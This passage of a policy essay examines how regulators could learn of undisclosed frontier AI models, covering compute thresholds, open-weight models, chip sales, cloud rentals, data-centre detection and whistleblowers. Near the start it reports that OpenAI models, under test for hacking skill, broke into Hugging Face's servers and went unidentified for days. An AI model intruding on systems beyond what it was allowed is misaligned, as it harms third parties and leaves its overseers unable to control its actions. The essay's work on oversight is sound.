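Outsiders still knew little about the model a month later. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) attributes to the same model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times, the company had not disclosed the model's name or published the prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working towards a release but had given no date. Mathematicians could check the proofs, many of them by computer, but the proofs did not show how the model behaved with access to a company's servers.

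The third model became known because it did damage. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when, on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

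On 21 July, ten days after the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. The unreleased model had by then been in use for at least ten days, and possibly much longer, since OpenAI's account gives no date for its first use. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, never intended for release, and that it had since deactivated it. Gizmodo later asked how the prototype was related to Astra and had received no answer by the time it published.

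Hugging Face detected the intruder but could not identify it, and OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to recognise the models as its own, according to The Decoder. A duty to report incidents would not have alerted a regulator during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report. The company never meant to sell the prototype, so the public might not have heard of it at all if the test had stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

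On 24 November, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, citing more than two dozen employees and other insiders familiar with the companies' internal debates. The company replies she quotes did not dispute this. She does not say how many such models there were or when staff began using them, so no delay can be calculated. The public may already have known about some of them. Her examples are the OpenAI mathematics model, the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion and a "research" version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Besides speaking to journalists, insiders can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains.

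### Models that have not come to light

These cases prove that leading developers use models the public has not heard of, but they give no basis for estimating how many. We know about each case only because something made the model public. A model that employees used for two years without a leak, an accident or a publishable discovery would not be among these cases.

The delays, such as a week for the mathematics model and a month for Mythos Preview, are misleading for the same reason. A list made at the end of 2026 can't include a model that went into use that spring but won't come to light until 2028, so it overrepresents short delays.

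Some models are also more likely to be disclosed than others. A developer gets credit for a model that solves famous problems, and if a model breaks into another company's servers, the victim can raise the alarm. Neither applies to a model that quietly writes training code for its developer. The known cases also come from two American companies that journalists follow closely, and a less prominent developer might not get that attention.

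These cases also do not show that regulators were uninformed. Government testers had access to Mythos Preview, and the confidential summaries under California's SB 53 could cover models the public does not know about. OpenAI's prototype may or may not have appeared in one. Someone trying to find out whether an unannounced model was also undeclared would have to compare the company's own list of models with what it had told officials, and the public can see neither.

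## Small developers and developers abroad

The companies behind Mythos Preview and the OpenAI prototype were well known long before those models became public knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell also worry about developers that a regulator has never heard of. They write that if many small labs can produce new foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt), outsiders may miss much of what those labs do. A small lab could train a model from scratch with more efficient methods, modify an open-weight model, or pool computers at many sites. These routes differ greatly in cost and in the capability of the resulting model.

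### Training from scratch with better methods

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that efficiency triples every year. The same capability would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the first developer to reach the capability, but a little over two years later, a newcomer using the best methods could legally reach it without reporting anything.

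The tripling is an illustration, and the timing depends heavily on it. The capability would stay above the threshold for 3.3 years if efficiency doubled each year, and for 1.7 years if it quadrupled. Moonshot recently said that design changes made its model Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. If developers achieved that gain every year, the compute needed for the capability would drop below 10^25 FLOP after two and a half years. But this is a company's own figure for two of its models, not an annual rate for the industry. A small lab would also have to learn the methods, which leading developers often keep secret.

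The threshold in the example comes from the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Steptoe. The capability test doesn't help much with the newcomer either, because by the third year its model will probably be well behind the most advanced ones, even if it can do as much harm as the original model could.

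A regulator could lower the threshold, but this would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2023, a database of notable models held 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would have covered nearly five times as many models. Many of the additional models would not have had the capability in question, because compute alone does not distinguish an efficient training run from a wasteful one.

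The database also leaves out obscure models, which a regulator would find hardest to trace. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, reported that at least 324 models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Only 156 of them met Epoch's criteria for a notable model, such as wide use or a high training cost.

### Forecasts and counts

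A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep making larger ones. To forecast how many models a threshold would cover, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing and estimated the share that developers would use for training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, roughly as developers had done in the past. The table shows their median forecasts from 1,000 simulations, with 90% ranges in brackets. Each figure includes models from earlier years.

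| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI used a different method and reached a similar estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high scenario.

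The forecast of 45 models by the end of 2025 looks reasonable given the counts so far. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP up to the middle of that year, compared with the 24 it had counted at the end of 2024. It lists another 22 that it thinks were probably smaller but cannot rule out. The list ends too early to test the 2026 forecast. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

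There are far fewer developers than models. About a dozen developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The median forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and the reports on them might come from a few dozen companies or fewer. Handling those reports would be a lot of work, but the regulator would at least know who most of the companies were.

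Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They estimate that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The regulator's workload would stay steady, but older capabilities would fall outside the rule much sooner than under a fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, and the threshold would rise at the same rate. If the capability in the earlier example took the largest run of its day, the threshold would start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that run's compute. With the compute needed for the capability falling by a factor of three each year, developers could reach it below the threshold in less than eleven months. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator that wants to examine the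 newest models, but it does little to control a particular dangerous capability.

### Modifying an open-weight model

A small developer can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. How capable its product can be then depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag behind closed models by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on a combined index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

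Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a cyber lag of four to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models.

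Published tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi similarly thought that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

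A model several months behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

Hardware is a greater obstacle than the download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who download the model can't run it on their own machines, but a start-up can rent the chips. Smaller models are also an option. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

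The claim that there are too many developers to watch is strongest for those who modify existing models. The software newsletter Technically reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by March 2026. Most of them presumably changed nothing important. But Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 and did most of the training for Composer 2 itself, and Epoch AI's counts leave out modified models of this kind. A regulator that tried to deal with everyone who modifies a model would also encounter firms too small to pay a fine that would deter them.

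Far fewer developers make the base models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) covers 13 significant open-weight developers, and Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed ones. But new developers do appear, such as the US start-up Arcee AI, which began releasing versions of a 400-billion-parameter model in January 2026. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) says he had not known of the company, although he follows such releases closely. He found out about it because it published its weights, and a start-up that kept a similar model to itself would have been easier to miss.

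### Pooling scattered computers

A developer could also split a training run among several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

A rough calculation shows when splitting a training run across sites would be worthwhile. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one site with 5,000 chips would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 19 months. Ten such sites could finish the larger run in two months if sending data between them took no time. In practice, the transfers would slow the run, which is one reason developers prefer to keep their chips together.

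Pooling therefore helps an organisation that already has tens of thousands of chips and wants to avoid attention. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres while such runs are legal, and to become scattered and secret if an international agreement bans them. They are predicting how a well-funded state would cheat, which gives little support to the idea that small labs will soon train frontier models by pooling. There is much less evidence for that idea than for modified open-weight models.

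### How long concentration helps a regulator

The newest models are becoming more expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold each year. If that continued, the hardware for the largest run would cost $200 billion in 2030, and about 11 notable models that year would use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. If only one or two developers kept up that growth in investment, about three models would. Carpenter and Ezell think costs like these could leave a few dominant firms, which would make approval regulation easier to run.

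Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, but how many can do so depends on the largest model's share of compute. At most two developers can train at that scale if the largest model takes half of the compute used for all models released in a year, and up to 20 can if it takes 5%. Epoch AI's high scenario, in which investment is spread widely, has more than 50 models near the frontier in 2030.

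High costs limit who can reach a new capability first, but everyone else can get it once someone publishes weights that match it. On the late-2026 estimates, that happens roughly three to seven months after the closed model's release, though the gap may be longer when measured on private tests. If an AI regulator took the FDA's usual six to ten months to review the closed model, people might be able to download a similar one before the review ended.

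The regulator could gain time by starting its review while a model is still in internal use, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models before releasing anything. Holding back a closed model might also slow its imitators. Zvi thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a technique called distillation, and developers can't easily distil a model they can't use. It is unclear how much time this would gain, because Zvi also thinks distillation explains only part of Kimi K3's performance.

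Concentration also helps the regulator with open weights. A few large companies publish the most capable open-weight models, so the regulator could try to review those models before publication. This would be difficult because most of these companies are in China.

### Well-known developers beyond a regulator's reach

Regulators in Washington and Brussels already know about Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and can test their open-weight models without their help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though they were well short of those of the best closed US models. A foreign model with public weights may therefore be easier to examine than an American company's internal model, but CAISI could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2.

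According to TechCentral, the US commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls in June 2026, days after their launch, because Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access only two weeks later. The order worked because Anthropic was an American company running the models on servers it controlled.

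A government's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to its own market. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models for the US. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, any model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part. His plan also exempts start-ups, so it might not cover a small lab that built something dangerous.

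The leverage depends on what the developer would lose. Moonshot has something to lose because it supplied Kimi K2.5 to Cursor under a commercial arrangement. Chinese developers' models accounted for 73% of the text that OpenRouter's users generated or processed in a week in early December 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). But high usage does not necessarily mean high income. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware. Losing the US market is a weak threat to a developer that gives its model away there and earns most of its money elsewhere. The EU has had limited success even in getting developers to publish summaries of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries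 assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, found only one Chinese provider that had published the required summary.

Domestic companies that use foreign models are easier to regulate than the foreign developers. A government could forbid cloud providers to host an unapproved model, or forbid firms like Cursor to build on it. Because the largest models need so much hardware, a hosting ban would affect most of their users. Some organisations already avoid Chinese models for compliance or branding reasons, according to several people who spoke to Understanding AI. These organisations play a role a little like that of insurers for drugs, except that they are judging a model's origin, and no regulator has approved or rejected the model.

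None of this recovers the copies people have already downloaded. A ban on hosting would reduce casual use, but someone who wanted the model for an attack could run it privately or in another country. A government could also restrict open weights more broadly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. Such a ban could have stopped American developers from publishing weights, but Moonshot could have kept publishing its own in China.

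### Relocation and the example of European drug rules

Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that countries where compliance is cheaper could attract AI labs and data centres, and that some governments may pay to build their own. They give no example of a developer that has moved.

Moving would be difficult at present because the chips are concentrated in a few places. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. But they also find the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, most of the computing power a developer will have in two years does not exist yet, so the developer could leave its existing data centres where they are and build the next ones abroad.

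Controlling market access would discourage some companies from moving their training to a laxer country, because they would still need approval to sell the model in the stricter one. This control works less well for internal deployment. A company could train a model abroad, use it there for research and sell only the results, so the stricter country would have no sale of the model to block.

Competition between regulators does not always weaken the rules. European countries used to have a lower standard for approving drugs than the US did. They accepted weaker trials, and they took summaries in place of full data. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the US rather than the reverse, and many observers now consider Europe's drug regulation the stricter of the two.

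The drug example is encouraging, but drugs differ from AI in ways that probably matter. A company that wanted American sales had to satisfy the FDA wherever its laboratories were, so it gained less by moving. Weak drug rules also mainly endanger a country's own patients, which gives its government a reason to tighten them. The harm from an AI model can spread across borders, so a lax country might bear only a small part of it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs, though they worry that full uniformity would prevent countries from learning from each other's experiments.

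It is also less clear which country would set the example. The US had the stricter drug rules, but Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June 2026, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". So far, countries have copied a milder institution, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models. The US, Japan and Canada created similar bodies after Britain did. A government can set up a testing institute without stopping any of its own companies from releasing a model, so it takes much less risk by going first.

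## Detecting undeclared development from computing power, buildings and insiders

A large training run needs chips, a building, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. Chip makers, cloud providers, power companies, local permit offices and employees therefore all know something about it, even if the developer files nothing. How much they can reveal depends mostly on the size of the run.

### How much hardware a large run needs

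Suppose again that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. This is a plausible speed for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that researchers still use as a unit for comparing hardware. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 32,000 chips for 90 days. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts (MW).

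Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates both the power and the computing capacity of the largest data centres. At four American sites that mainly use Nvidia chips, its estimates imply 0.81 to 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (the computing capacity of one H100). The last column of the table uses 0.85 kilowatts.

| Training compute | Chip-days | H100s needed for 90 days | Power with H100s | Power with newer chips |
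|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 2.7 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 45 MW | 27 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 320,000 | 450 MW | 270 MW |

These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI says add 20 to 50%. They also assume that newer chips' advantage over the H100 is as large in real training as it is in peak speed. Less efficient chips make a run easier to notice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 67 MW.

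A developer that trains more slowly needs a smaller site. Spread over a year, the 10^26 run would take about 8,000 H100s and 11 MW, and better training methods would reduce both further.

### Chip sales

Regulators can find out who bought AI chips by asking the few companies that make and distribute them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible at present, so governments already know where almost all new chips are made.

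Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. A developer can divide its training among several buildings, but it still has to obtain the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors to check whether owners had reported all their hardware.

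Researchers without access to those records have to estimate how many chips are sold and where they end up. Epoch AI's database of chip sales relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes another database, which uses customs and production data to estimate which countries the chips end up in.

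Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the others, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips performed like H100s, they could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

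That is a worst case, because the missing chips probably belong to many small owners, and a regulator with the sellers' records could identify many of them. But a sales record only proves who bought the chips. The buyer may have resold them or rented them out, and the record doesn't show whether anyone used them to train a model.

### Cloud customers

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Someone who rents 32,000 chips for three months is a very large customer, and the provider can see this without looking at the customer's code or data.

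Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would give cloud providers a similar duty. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the reporting requirement. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

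This leaves a large gap in what the US government can learn. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026, explains that the US did not cap how much computing power customers could use remotely, even on its more advanced chips. Its author knew of no cloud provider that told the public or the government how much Chinese customers were renting. Providers must still screen customers against sanctions lists, but a regulator cannot learn from this who is training a large model.

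A legal duty on computing providers to check their customers would help most with developers who rent openly but have not reported their model. It would help less with customers who used a front company or divided the work among several providers, unless the providers' reports went to one office that could compare them. Even an accurate report would not show whether a customer was developing a new model, because a company might rent the same number of chips to run an existing one for its users. The duty would also not cover developers that use their own data centres.

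### Electricity and permits

Power companies know how much electricity each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while AI data centres draw a large and fairly steady load, as do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which could draw as much as 500 MW. Electricity records can therefore give a regulator a list of places to check but can't identify an AI developer.

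The proposed treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. It also notes that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the power company's records, but its generators usually need a permit.

Local governments hold those permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most US data centres need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. An application may list the owner, the address, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. This can reveal a site before it is finished, although plans change and some local governments don't publish the documents.

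An official who reads a permit may also not recognize the name on it. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how companies use holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, to keep projects quiet. A regulator that could demand the names of the real owners would have an advantage over the public.

A developer can also build more than its permits allow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025. After local people complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Colossus was already well known, and someone had paid for the flight specifically to look at its turbines.

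### Satellite images

Commercial satellite companies sell pictures of almost any place on Earth, from about $15 per square kilometre. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse as large as a data centre rarely has all three.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. At 0.1 MW, the facility fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

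The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

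Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one without knowing where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding new sites but much better for following construction. In April 2025, for example, the builder of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

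### Epoch AI's survey of data centres

Epoch AI's public survey combines most of these sources and is the best test of what outsiders can find. Its researchers first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, existing databases or social media, then search satellite images and permits for details. For instance, after reading in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they looked through images of Madison County and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

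Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group usually has little direct information about power, but can work out computing capacity and cost once it has an estimate. A statistical model estimates cooling capacity from the type of equipment and the number and size of its fans. At Google's site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

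The method can produce large errors if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI reduces such errors by comparing sources. Its six estimates for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. It thinks about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

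Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025) presented the first version of the survey, which covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of this computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate had risen to 46% by 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI's researchers are much more certain about what is at each site than about how much computing power the survey misses.

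Epoch AI looks for the largest data centres first, and their owners have often announced them, so a regulator should not read 44% as the chance of finding a hidden one. The researchers warn that they may never hear of some obscure sites, and that many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power.

A 450 MW site built for a 10^27 run would be among the largest in the world and very hard to miss. The fifth largest on Epoch AI's list has 636 MW. An analyst could recognise a site for a 10^26 run, at 27 to 45 MW, in a satellite image, but nobody might think to look for one that small, though the survey includes some sites under 50 MW. According to the survey, Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, but this design will probably become less common as chips run hotter. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25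 FLOP needs less than 5 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably reveal.

### Known buildings and unknown workloads

Even a perfect survey of buildings would not show a regulator what the computers inside were doing. Epoch AI warns that it often doesn't know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's cost, power and likely chip types, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

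A big training run takes up very little of the capacity of the largest sites. Epoch AI puts the site in Abilene at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. Spread over 90 days, the run would use about 3% of the site. Data centres typically draw only 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, so an extra 3% would not stand out. A 10^27 FLOP run would use nearly a third of the site over the same period, which would be much harder to overlook.

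Undeclared training runs are quickly becoming easier to hide in large data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the share needed for a run of a given size has halved at the same rate. A well-known company that wanted to train an undeclared model would have little reason to build a secret data centre, because it could use a small part of a known one.

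### Three checks and six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one state could check whether another is keeping to an agreement on AI. Owners and users of large amounts of AI computing power would first declare what they have and what they use it for. An inspector would then check three things.

An inspector must check three things. The first is that declared uses are as described and comply with the rules. If a company says that it trained a certain model on certain data, the inspector needs evidence that it did so and that the model passes any required tests. The second is that a declared data centre has no other large uses. The third is that there are no hidden data centres and no large collection of chips spread over many places. A violator will look for the check that is easiest to defeat, so inspecting declared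 models well does little good if nobody looks for hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all three checks by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed logs of the programs and data they have run | Existing features are probably open to hacking, and owners may have to replace chips |
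| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has fully solved the analysis, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Meters show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and a site may need very many sensors |
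| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could use the last three with relatively little preparation, but the first three need years of research and testing before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a violator could defeat them even if analysts used them well.

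With the sensors, an inspector could do something like a financial audit. The inspector would estimate the total chip-hours available at a site, subtract the hours that the declared work needed, and ask about the remainder. The inspector would also check that the declared work was real by rerunning random segments of it on trusted computers and comparing the results. But an audit of the Abilene site could miss a run that used 3% of its capacity if the measurements were off by 5%. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods work best when a small amount of undeclared use is tolerable.

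Logs kept by the chips themselves could be far more precise, but only if the chips' owners could not tamper with them. The technologies meant to prevent such tampering have a poor record so far. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's in 2024. Manufacturers can't repair every such flaw after a chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

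Ordinary inspections need much less new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. The main obstacle is political, because a government or company has to let the inspectors in. Counting would help establish where the chips are, but it would not show what they are computing.

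Baker and colleagues designed their system for rivals such as the US and China, where a whole government may help conceal a violation. A national regulator has an easier task with a company on its own territory. If the law allows it, the regulator can demand records from the company's chip supplier, cloud provider and power company, none of which has much reason to lie for it. The regulator could probably detect much undeclared development with imperfect sensors and ordinary inspections.

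### Employees, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Employees know things that can't be learned by observing a building, such as what a model is for and whether the company has told anyone about it. Many people usually work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A company that wanted to hide such a model would have to keep many people quiet, although a small project could involve fewer.

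The EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports from such people. According to Help Net Security, engineers, contractors and compliance staff can submit them through a secure inbox in any EU language. Officials can use the inbox to ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is, which helps if a first tip about an undeclared model lacks the detail needed to act on it. Companies that build on somebody else's model can complain about the supplier through a separate channel, but they have to give their names.

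California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, among others, that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The channel may help a company correct an honest mistake, but it is unlikely to expose a model that management is hiding. SB 53 does not cover a technician who notices an unfamiliar training run, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law.

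These channels depend on someone deciding to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials could also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to stop them from talking, and that governments could offer financial rewards. Interviews might also bring out information that people didn't mean to reveal. But employees can only report breaches they recognise, and someone who works on a model may not know whether the company declared it. Baker and colleagues would therefore let staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence.

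Automation may gradually make insiders a weaker source of evidence. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues still expect some to remain, such as managers and the workers who maintain the data centres.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the developer's cooperation, which makes them especially useful abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. But an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, and another government may suspect the agency of making up the evidence. A secret report may be most useful to a regulator as a reason to send inspectors who can gather evidence openly.

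### False alarms, privacy and power

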